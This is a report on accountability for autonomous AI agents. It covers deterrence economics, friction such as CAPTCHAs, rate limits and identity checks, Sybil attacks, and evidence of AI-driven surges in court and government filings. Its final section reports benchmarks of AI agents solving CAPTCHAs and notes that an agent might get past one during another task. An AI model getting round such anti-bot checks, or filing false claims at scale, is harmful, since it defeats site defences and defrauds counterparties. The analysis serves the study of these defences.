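# Accountability mechanisms for autonomous AI agents acting at machine speed

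## What it means to hold an AI agent to account

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running code, without a person approving each step. Accountability means that others can trace an act to someone who must explain it, and can penalise that person and make them repair the harm. The usual methods of securing accountability developed around people, who act slowly and mostly do one thing at a time. These methods are harder to apply to agents because one operator can run thousands of agents at little cost, and because several firms usually influence what each agent does.

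*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which exchange text with users, and from ordinary programs, which follow fixed instructions. An agent acts on the outside world, for instance on a flight-booking site, and can work from a loosely worded request. The term still covers a wide range of systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products, all of which could reliably make at least three calls to outside tools unaided and could both read and change things on a computer. Of the 30, 24 had come out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Some of the chat assistants waited for the user after each round of actions, while two of the browser agents gave the user no way to intervene until the task was over.

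### The parties around an agent

The developer trains the model underlying the agent, the provider offers the agent as a service, and the operator sets it to work. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the counterparty is the person, firm or public body it deals with. One party may fill several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the model inside ChatGPT Agent and sells the agent. HubSpot, a business software company, offers agents that run on OpenAI's models and that its customers configure. Staufer and colleagues call this second kind of agent a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or can see into the other's contribution.

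In a hypothetical case, an operator sets an agent to file false refund claims with an online shop. The shop is the counterparty. The operator is also the principal because it keeps the money. The developer and the provider may be two companies that know nothing of the scheme, though each could perhaps have made it harder to carry out.

Political scientists met the difficulty of deciding who is answerable long before AI. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, discusses it as the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a public decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. People who build AI systems report a similar problem. In *No One to Blame* (2026), an AI engineer finds it "difficult to point the finger at someone". On the technical side, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that no single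 actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

One response is to divide the responsibility in advance. In a framework for agents launched in January 2026, Singapore's government asks organisations to allocate clear responsibilities across developers, deployers, operators and end users, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) also favoured assigning responsibility beforehand. They added that who bears liability changes how both sides of a transaction behave. A shopping platform that must pay for agents' misdeeds will restrict what agents can do there and demand strict proof of identity. If customers must pay, they will be slow to use agents.

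### Four parts of accountability

Scholars disagree about what accountability is. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. The concept still has a fairly stable core. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some writers limit the definition to reporting and debate, but Bovens includes consequences, arguing that without the possibility of a sanction the actor is merely supplying information. Cranefield and Oren's survey adds that the public also expects remedies: correcting the error, compensation, and steps to prevent a recurrence.

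These accounts mostly assume that the forum knows whom to summon. A minister has a name and an office, but an agent that filed a refund claim may have neither, so tracing needs to be a separate part of accountability, alongside explanation, penalty and repair. Johan Olsen's definition, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, provides a precedent because it starts with establishing facts and assigning causality.

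In the refund case the four parts look like this:

- Tracing takes two links, as He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, point out: one from the claim to the agent that filed it, and one from that agent to its principal.
- Explaining means that the operator has to say what the agent's instructions were and why the claim went in. "The agent acted autonomously" does not count as an explanation. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that what looks like a system deciding always goes back to objectives, constraints and permissions that people chose.
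- Penalising could mean a fine, a ban or a prosecution. It has to reach a person or a firm, since agents are not legal entities, and since in the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) sanctions did not deter the agent that received most of them.
- Repairing the harm means that the shop gets its money back.

Any of the four can fail while others succeed. A complete log of an agent's actions is little use to a shop that cannot find out who ran the agent. As He and colleagues observe, one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no one to sue. If the shop does find the operator, the money may already be spent, and the shop will get only an explanation. An insurer may cover the loss even if nobody ever learns who caused it.

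Accountability, in Bovens's sense, looks back at an act. He treats it as one form of control among several, alongside direct orders and financial incentives. Preventive measures, such as a spending cap or a sandbox that keeps an agent away from live systems, work before the act and require nobody to answer for anything. He et al. argue that prevention cannot replace accountability, because no preventive system catches everything and someone must answer for the harms that slip through. They also claim that only a reliable path from an act to a definite legal person carries legal force, and that neither transparency nor reputation can replace it. Some of them work for the bodies behind China's national identity system for agents, so the conclusion suits them. They seem right on the narrow point that legal force requires such a path, since a lawsuit needs a defendant. But they concede that the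 person at the end of the path may be a front for whoever is really responsible.

Deterrence blurs the line between looking back and looking ahead, because people who expect to answer for an act may refrain from it. Deterrence depends on what people stand to lose by acting, and AI agents change that.

### What changes when software does the acting

Anyone who deals with a public office has to learn the rules, fill in the forms and put up with the tedium. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) shows how agents could reduce all three burdens. It collects 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. These cases cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, but they do suggest that AI need not be fully autonomous to have this effect. In 87% of the cases a language model had cheaply produced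 legally sophisticated text, and in almost all of them people still handled the rest of the process by hand.

Speed matters because most supervision runs at a human pace. Medsker and Virmani attribute what they call an "accountability vacuum" partly to autonomous systems acting faster than human overseers can intercept them. If the shop's staff review refunds each morning, a night's worth of false claims may already have gone through.

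Software is also easy to copy, so many copies of the same model can run at once. Chan and colleagues call each running copy an agent instance, with its own user, history and tools. Two instances may behave differently and so deserve different treatment. If the shop blocks only one instance, the operator's other instances can keep working, but blocking every agent built on the same model shuts out honest customers.

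Agents can also delegate tasks to other agents or to people. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect this to become much more common as markets for agents develop. They worry that each agent in a long chain will comply with any request that breaks no explicit rule and hand it on, so that a misunderstanding at the top spreads downwards unquestioned. Each handover also adds a link that an investigator has to reconstruct. The Institute for Security and Technology's workshop similarly warned of a coming "traceability crisis", because work that crosses several tools, platforms and organisations can hide the person behind it.

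### When misuse pays

The effect of cheap action on deterrence takes only a line of algebra to state. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Let *Y* be the income from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment in money terms and *U* the value that the offender puts on an outcome. The expected utility of offending is then

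*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*).

For someone indifferent to risk, only the average outcome counts, and the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Write *g* for the gain and *e* for the effort, meaning the time and money that the offence uses up. Misuse pays when

*g* > *e* + *pf*.

In words, the gain has to exceed the effort plus the chance of being caught times the penalty.

The following figures for the refund scheme are invented. A false claim gains $20, has a 5% chance of being caught and carries a $300 penalty if caught, so the expected penalty is $15 a claim. For simplicity, the gain counts whether or not the claim is caught.

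| Per claim | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Effort | $10.00 | $0.05 |
| Expected penalty | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Total cost | $25.00 | $15.05 |
| Net result | −$5.00 | +$4.95 |

The person stands to lose $5 on each claim, so they don't make any. The agent's operator clears $4.95 per claim, or about $49,500 on 10,000 claims. The law and the shop's fraud checks are the same in both columns, but the agent removes nearly all of the $10 of effort, which had helped deter people even though nobody designed it to. The expected penalty alone must now exceed the gain. For that, the shop would have to catch more than 6.65% of claims, or the penalty would have to rise above $399.

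Becker's formula also simplifies by letting the offender keep the gain after conviction, whereas a version on FindLaw's reference pages counts the gain only for offenders who escape. If the shop takes back the $20 on every claim it catches, 10,000 claims yield $39,500, and the conclusion for both columns doesn't change.

Attitudes to risk make more difference, because fear of a single bad outcome restrains individuals but hardly deters someone who misuses agents in bulk. A person who files one claim faces a 5% chance of losing $290, which would put many people off even at better odds. An operator who files 10,000 separate claims can expect the shop to catch about 500, and chance typically moves the operator's total by only about $6,500 in either direction.

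That result depends on the claims being separate. If the shop traces the first claim it catches to the operator and then refuses everything else from that source, the operator gets through 20 claims on average and makes about $99. Tracing claims to their operator can therefore matter more than the size of the fine.

The formula also treats a 5% chance of a $300 penalty as equal to a 50% chance of a $30 one. But *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites the finding from deterrence research that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the sanction. Becker reports the same generalisation from people with judicial experience, and in his model it implies that offenders like risk.

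Few people do this arithmetic. Becker says his approach assumes neither perfect knowledge nor "lightning-fast calculation". Schmitz and colleagues grant that individuals rarely act in the financially optimal way, because of stigma and other psychological obstacles, but they note that the cost-benefit model often describes whole populations well. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, for example, reports rose by 33%. The condition is therefore a better guide to how the amount of misuse changes when effort falls than to what any one person will do.

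A more serious limit is that much of the harm agents do is accidental. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, and the autonomy of agents makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage. Most of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected came from ordinary users acting in good faith. An honest customer's agent could misread the shop's refund policy and file the same 10,000 claims, at the same cost to the shop, without anyone having weighed $20 against $15.05. A penalty can then work only by influencing how carefully people test and supervise an agent before they release it. The shop still needs to know whose agent it was and to recover its $200,000.

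## How effort, delay and identity checks deterred misuse

The $10 of effort that keeps the person in the refund example from filing false claims is a form of friction, which is any effort, expense, delay or exposure that an action imposes on whoever takes it. Friction can deter misuse by making each act harder or more expensive, screening out people who value the act little, giving defenders time to notice, and exposing the person who acts. Most barriers work in more than one of these ways, but CAPTCHAs, paperwork, rate limits and bank identity checks each show one of them clearly.

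### What friction does

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, usually a picture of distorted letters, that people can solve but software could not, at least when the puzzles were new. A website that uses one creates an account only after the applicant solves it. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) argues that CAPTCHAs mainly add a cost to abuse rather than prevent it. By 2010 anyone could pay a service to have people solve the puzzles for as little as $1 per thousand, so a CAPTCHA could cost an abuser as little as a tenth of a cent. It stopped only abusers who earned less than that from an account. In the inequality *g* > *e* + *pf*, a CAPTCHA slightly increases the effort *e* and leaves the expected penalty *pf* unchanged.

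Paperwork also takes effort, which affects who applies. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use "ordeal" for a pure loss that applicants must bear to qualify for a benefit. Suppose that one applicant would get 100 units of well-being from a welfare payment and another would get 10, and that the agency can't tell which is which. If filling in forms and queuing takes 11 units of well-being from each applicant, the second won't apply, while the first will still gain 89. The agency can therefore screen out the applicant who would benefit less without measuring anyone's need.

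People who want something more are not necessarily more honest. A form that takes $10 worth of effort deters a liar seeking $20 no more than it deters a customer with a genuine $20 complaint. In the refund example, the form deters the liar only because he also faces an expected penalty of $15, which the honest customer does not. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that a restriction can deter impostors by itself only if it burdens them substantially more than it burdens the intended recipients. A shop gets closer to this by asking for a photograph of the damaged goods, which an honest customer can easily take but a liar has to fake.

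A rate limit is a cap on how many actions one account, address or person may take in a given time. The shop's server counts each account's claims, refuses any above the cap, and resets the count when the period ends. This doesn't make any single claim harder to file, but it gives staff time to notice misuse. Suppose the shop accepts two claims a day from each account and its staff need three days to spot a suspicious pattern. One account can then collect at most six false refunds, or $120, before staff close it. Without the cap, an agent could file all 10,000 claims, worth $200,000, on the first night. The most the shop can lose through one account is the cap multiplied by the staff's reaction time and the value of a claim, so lowering the cap can compensate for a slow reaction.

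Banks check identity mainly so that they can name a customer later. A new customer gives a name, date of birth and address, which the bank compares with a passport or another official document. The bank keeps a record and links the account's later payments to it, so it can tell a court who received stolen money. The check might take half an hour, a trivial inconvenience compared with what a fraudster could steal. It deters fraud by raising the chance of punishment, *p*.

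A verified name also links a customer's claims, so the shop can stop a whole series after catching one false claim. If the customer uses a new name each time, the sixtieth false claim is no riskier for the customer than the first.

### Why honest users hardly noticed

People put up with these barriers because they seldom met them. Someone who opens an e-mail account solves one CAPTCHA and may use the account for years. A spammer sending millions of messages has to get past a new CAPTCHA for each replacement account, because the e-mail provider keeps closing the old ones.

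Each message earns almost nothing. Motoyama and colleagues take over an earlier estimate that spam advertising medicines brought in about $0.00001 per message, or a thousandth of a cent. With CAPTCHAs at a tenth of a cent, a new account pays for itself only after 100 messages, and the spammer's profit depends on how soon the provider notices. On those prices, sending a million messages works out as follows:

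| Messages before the provider closes the account | Accounts needed | Cost of CAPTCHAs | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | $20 | $10 | −$10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $1 | $10 | $9 |

In every row, an honest user spends a few seconds, once. The revenue figure is shaky because it comes from a single study of spam not sent through webmail accounts. Motoyama and colleagues note that such spam generally reaches fewer inboxes than webmail spam, so the break-even point may come sooner than 100 messages. The same reasoning applies at other prices.

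They also conclude that a website can hold back stronger checks, such as sending a code to a mobile phone, until an account nears the point at which abuse would become profitable. These checks cost the site more and annoy its customers more than a CAPTCHA does, but with this approach most honest users will never see them. Google was already doing something similar in 2010, requiring phone codes after signs such as repeated registrations from one internet address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, but anecdotal evidence suggests that by then they were hard to find at any price.

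Spam was an unusually good target for friction because it did so much damage for so little gain. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. Each message earned so little that a burden too small for an honest user to notice could wipe out the profit. False refund claims are much harder to deter with friction, because each one brings in $20, two million times as much as a spam message.

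### Rate limits need scarce identities

A cap of two claims a day per account restrains a person with one account, but an operator with 5,000 accounts can file 10,000 claims a day without exceeding it. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, think this kind of evasion is usually possible because online identities are disposable, though people often blame anonymity. A banned user simply opens another account or connects from another address.

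In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) showed how hard it is to keep identities scarce when nobody is in charge of issuing them. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work without a central operator. Such a network might store a file on three machines so that no single faulty or hostile one can destroy it. If one machine poses as all three, the file loses that protection. Douceur calls forging multiple identities in this way a Sybil attack.

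Without an authority to vouch for strangers, a computer can tell that two of them are distinct only by setting a task that one machine could not do for both. It might give each of them a large amount of data to store, or a hard puzzle to solve within a time limit. Douceur proves that such tests have severe limits:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass for ρ participants. If the shop admitted any account that could do the work of one cheap phone, someone with the computing power of 5,000 phones could open 5,000 accounts.
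- Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can pass it, free the equipment and pass it again under another name, without end.
- Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes matters worse. Once an attacker controls as many identities as the rules require for a recommendation, those identities can vouch for any number of further fakes.

Douceur concludes that the tests would work only under conditions that no large network can realistically meet, including nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous testing across the whole system. The remaining option is a central body that certifies identities, openly or in effect. A rate limit on accounts is therefore only as strong as the registration behind it. The limit works about as well as the controls on passports or payment cards if opening an account requires one of those, but hardly works if a free e-mail address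 is enough.

### Distrusting newcomers or charging them

Identities that are easy to create also weaken reputation, which many online communities use in place of formal checks. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her, she moved to another. When last heard from, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

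They built a model to see how such behaviour affects cooperation. Players meet in random pairs, round after round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the history of any name. Permanent names sustain cooperation because players can punish whoever cheated in the previous round. If names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by returning in the next round as a newcomer.

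The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this keeps everyone honest, but one person who presses the wrong key, or who enjoys causing trouble, brings the whole community down. A sturdier convention is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time and the newcomers put up with it, so that a fresh name is worth less than an old one with a clean record. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff per round is then

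1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 when names are permanent. (This holds for a large population in which mistakes are rare.) When a tenth of the players leave each round, about 5% of the value of cooperation disappears. When a quarter leave, the loss is about 14%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which members distrust newcomers. Even a well-designed community of well-meaning people would need this distrust as long as members can freely take new names. People who traded cards for the game Magic online, for example, expected anyone without a reputation to mail their card first. A shop could likewise refund long-standing customers at once and make new ones wait until the returned goods arrive.

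The other option is to charge for each name. A large enough fee makes it unprofitable to cheat and start again under a new name, so everyone can trust newcomers from the outset. But the same fee is a greater burden on poor players than on wealthy ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given fee matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones, and a tenth of the players leave each round. Cheating gains a player 1 per round, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player expects to stay for ten rounds and gain only about 10 from taking part, so a fee that high would keep the poor out.

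The preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once. It hides the person's real name from other players while making a bad reputation permanent. It also brings back the central authority, which has to recognise anyone who has applied before.

### Barriers that nobody built

CAPTCHAs, rate limits and bank identity checks obstruct people by design. Nichols and Zeckhauser use a small model of the tax system to show that governments can have good reason to obstruct even the people they want to help. In the model, a government taxes a high earner to support a low earner, but it can observe only what people earn, not what they are able to earn. If support is too generous, the high earner will work less and pose as a low earner. In their numerical example, when the low earner is free to earn any amount, the government can pay them at most 1.25, and they choose to earn 4.375.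 If the government cuts off support above an income of 3.6, posing becomes less attractive to the high earner. The government can then raise the payment to 1.575, which leaves the low earner better off despite the restriction. By the same reasoning, a shop whose claim procedure deters cheats can afford a more generous refund policy.

Lawmakers tacitly relied on many barriers that nobody had designed. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls these latent structural constraints, meaning burdens that follow from the state of technology and make some conduct too laborious to become common. A fence, by contrast, is an explicit structural constraint because somebody put it up on purpose. One of his examples is court records, which are open to the public and can contain social security numbers and financial details. When the records were on paper, a person looking for these details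 had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search through what might be thousands of pages. The labour protected people's privacy well enough that a law against such searches would have seemed pointless. That protection disappeared when searchable court records appeared on public websites, although no legislature had voted to remove it.

Surden compares legal and structural control through the example of speeding. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but cannot exceed 100 miles an hour in a car built to go no faster. Prohibitive effort or expense works like the car's built-in limit, preventing an act without police or courts. But a technology that reduces the effort or expense can remove the whole restraint at once. Lawmakers may not anticipate this, because while an act stays rare they have little reason to ask what keeps it rare. As Surden points out, the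 lack of a law against an act therefore does not show that society decided to allow it.

Engineers can overlook such dependencies too. One storage network that Douceur discusses distinguished its members partly by their internet addresses, so it relied implicitly on the body that allocated those addresses. A proposed privacy feature in a newer version of the internet's addressing system would have removed much of that central allocation. Though unrelated to the storage network, this change would have undermined its defence against Sybil attacks.

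### The case against friction

Much of the burden of friction falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the 11-unit ordeal drives away an applicant who was eligible for the payment, and that person loses 10 units. The other applicant goes through the ordeal and loses 11 units, which nobody else receives. Together they are 21 units worse off, so the ordeal is worthwhile only if the money it saves does more than 21 units of good elsewhere.

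An ordeal can also be hardest on the wrong people. Eyal and Herlitz, who introduced a symposium on the ethics of ordeals, list long waits, travel and form-filling as conditions for some health services. All three are harder for someone seriously ill than for someone mildly unwell with time to spare. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a girl with viral encephalitis who wanted to be at home, but Medicaid, the American public insurance programme, would cover her only if she stayed in hospital. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser defend the rule on average, because most patients in great need would rather be in hospital anyway. That may be right about hospital beds, but it is a claim about what patients prefer, and the case for any ordeal depends on checking such claims.

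Commercial barriers turn away good customers as well. Motoyama and colleagues quote other researchers' anecdotal evidence that even fairly simple puzzles "can drive away a substantial number of potential customers". Latent barriers also hinder legitimate users. The work of reading paper court files hindered identity thieves, but it would have equally hindered a scholar comparing how judges sentence.

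Friction also failed to stop determined people with money, because they could hire others to deal with it. A 2006 advertisement drew bids equivalent to about $10 for every thousand CAPTCHAs solved. Four years later the price had fallen to as little as a tenth of that, and the industry could solve about a million a day. Motoyama and colleagues used puzzles in different languages to find out where the workers lived, and found many in China and others in India and Russia. One site paid its workers between $0.50 and $0.75 per thousand. At those wages, hiring people was cheaper than using software. A program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of the puzzles would have needed some 65 million attempts to beat hired labour on price, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before that. Fraudsters can get around identity checks in a similar way, by paying someone else to open a bank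 account in that person's own name.

Friction did reduce the number of abusers. The owner of one CAPTCHA-solving service told the researchers that he had thousands of customers, but that between five and ten of them accounted for 75% of the traffic. This is one owner's account of one business, though his other statements matched the researchers' tests of his service. Adding a cost to abuse should also produce this concentration, since small or inefficient abusers drop out and large ones treat the cost as a business expense. A CAPTCHA could cost them no more than the price of the cheapest labour able to solve it.

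## What happens to these barriers when agents do the work

People used to be the cheapest labour that could fill in a form or solve a puzzle. Where software can do the same work for less, an abuser pays only for the software to get past the barrier. The size of this change varies widely between barriers. Writing now costs almost nothing to produce, but leading models still could not solve some puzzles in 2026, and no software agent can appear in person at a counter.

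### Paperwork

Schmitz and colleagues found their 84 surges in demand for public services by searching 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and freedom of information. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI might have affected. Further calls to language models gathered and criticised evidence on them, and a person made the final decision. A service stayed in the dataset only if AI could make applying easier in a specific way, demand had changed accordingly, and officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one candidate in 25 passed. The whole search used about $200 of model time, an example of how cheap clerical work has become.

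Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did in the rest. Requests grew longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely attributed the rise to AI-written claims. Some of the letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

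Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents using government websites on their own, but their method could easily have missed it. An official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a letter, whereas a short form filled in by an agent looks like any other.

The dataset can't show how common these surges are, and AI's part in them is uncertain. Only 25 of the cases include yearly volumes, and some of those volumes began rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues point out that a sceptic would have to explain why so many unrelated officials made the same mistake. But officials in different countries read much the same news about AI, and an office with a backlog has reason to blame something outside its control.

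The pattern among the worst-hit services is more convincing than the count. Those services include the German social courts, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. In each, a successful submission is worth money to the sender or obliges the office to do a lot of work, and few rules limited how much anyone could send. The difficulty of writing a competent submission had kept the numbers down, and is a good example of what Surden calls a latent constraint.

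Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, usually with something small, such as guidance on using AI. In 21 cases (25%) they adopted their own AI tools, for instance to sort public comments. In 14 (17%) they added friction: Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. In another 13 (15%) they made small changes to the service itself. Schmitz and colleagues think these measures have mostly worked and that the strain so far is moderate, but did not measure the effect of any of them.

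### Going to court without a lawyer

American federal courts are a better place to look for an effect because they publish detailed records. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For about two decades, someone represented themselves in roughly 11% of cases. The share was still 11.4% in the 2023 financial year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

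The growth occurred where easier drafting would be expected to produce it. The number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year before the rise to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of defendants without lawyers, who unlike plaintiffs don't choose to go to court, fell slightly. The increase was steep in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where starting a case mainly requires telling a clear story, and almost absent in areas such as patents.

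Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints drafted by lawyers, so it does not give the rate among people representing themselves.

Whether AI caused the rise is harder to establish, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time. Shah and Levy say they don't estimate a causal effect, though their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that filings started climbing in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. People who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. The largest jump came in 2025, when federal agencies were dropping cases they would once have brought on people's behalf. The Georgetown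 paper also questions the reliability of AI detectors, which have a record of flagging human-written text, particularly by people writing in a second language.

The objection to the detector is the weakest of these. The detector flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, so it does not seem prone to false alarms on legal writing. It may well miss AI text that someone has reworded, but in that case 18% is an underestimate.

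Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, partly answer the rest by comparing ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. A new filing fee or a court backlog would affect both groups, so the comparison controls for it. By 2025, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for a trend that predated ChatGPT.

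Household debt can't be ruled out in the same way, since it mostly affects people outside prison. But Zhang and colleagues also looked at California's small-claims courts, which don't allow lawyers to appear and use a one-page claim form. If financial hardship were sending people to court, some of them should have filed there, but filings did not rise. The retreat of federal agencies could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the three-point rise the year before. AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, but nobody has shown how much.

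### What the extra cases were like

If the effort of drafting had screened out weak cases, easier drafting should have let more of them in. The evidence on this is mixed. Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before the spread of AI and 63% after. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints from civil rights and other statutory cases for features typical of AI prose, such as sentences of very even length. Among complaints written without a court template, those with high scores cited more law than the others, yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The score is only a proxy for AI use, and many recent cases are still open.

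Cohen-Sasson's results count against the idea that a few habitual litigants produced the surge. The plaintiff's name was new to his sample in 79.4% of the high-scoring complaints, compared with 70.2% of the others.

Courts have more work, though cases take about as long as before. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings) per court in their first 180 days than before the spread of AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, and the rest of the increase came from the larger number of cases.

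The filing fee did not prevent this. Filing a federal civil case costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts, but the court can waive the fee for someone who can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with his average filing counts, this implies the number who paid rose from about 2,400 a quarter to about 4,100.

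A model by Zhang and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose that a dispute is worth *v* to a person who wins it. Filing alone succeeds with probability π<sub>S</sub> and takes drafting effort worth *d*. A lawyer charges *p* and succeeds with the higher probability π<sub>L</sub>. If AI removes a share *a* of the drafting effort, filing alone is the best choice when

(1 − *a*)*d*/π<sub>S</sub> ≤ *v* ≤ (*p* − (1 − *a*)*d*)/(π<sub>L</sub> − π<sub>S</sub>).

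People file without a lawyer when a dispute is worth enough to justify the effort and the fee, but not enough to justify hiring a lawyer. In an invented example, filing alone takes $2,000 worth of drafting effort and has a 20% chance of winning, while a lawyer costs $10,000 and raises the chance to 50%. The plaintiff pays the $405 fee either way. Without AI, people in this example file alone over disputes worth between about $12,000 and $26,700. If AI removes 90% of the drafting effort, the range widens to between about $3,000 and $32,700.

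Most of the new cases in this example would come from people who previously wouldn't have gone to court. The fee still screens out some cases, since without it the lower limit would fall to $1,000. But it was always a small part of the total burden, and nobody set it to replace the effort of drafting.

### CAPTCHAs

Software built for the purpose could beat many CAPTCHAs before general-purpose agents existed. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, cites a 2023 comparison in which programs scored between 85% and 100% on the types with available data, while people scored between 50% and 85%. An agent built on a general model differs from such software because it might get past a CAPTCHA during some other task, without its operator arranging it.

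Researchers have tested such models on very different puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 225 puzzles of 20 modern types, on which people scored 93.3%. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports results on reCAPTCHA v2, a Google product used on real websites. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (early 2026) introduced puzzles designed to be hard for agents but easy for people, who solved 98.8% of them. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, then made some types harder. A further test in *HLL* accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and movements were also consistent with a genuine attempt.

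| Test | Best general model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modern puzzles (Luo and colleagues) | OpenAI o3 | 40% |
| Google reCAPTCHA v2 (Roundtable) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Puzzles designed against agents (*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*) | GPT-5.2 | 5.9% |
| Ordinary puzzles (Song and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% |
| Harder versions (Song and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% |
| Answer and behaviour both checked (Song and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% |

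The rows cover different puzzles, so they do not form a single trend. They do suggest that models have become good at ordinary puzzles, and that redesigned puzzles could still stop most models in early 2026. On the eight puzzle types that allowed it, checking behaviour cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 88% to 23.8%.

All of these models are now out of date, and the reports on newer ones conflict. According to 郑 (2026), in *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！*, a member of OpenAI's staff showed GPT-6 Astra completing all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot" on 7 September 2026. This is a browser game whose levels include parking a car and drawing a perfect circle, and no website relies on it for protection. The same month, Anthropic published an incident report in which one of its most capable models, available only to selected users, failed at a simple picture puzzle. *Are AIs Still Struggling with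 CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of the model going over the same images repeatedly until the puzzle expired. Each report describes a single episode, and neither gives a success rate.

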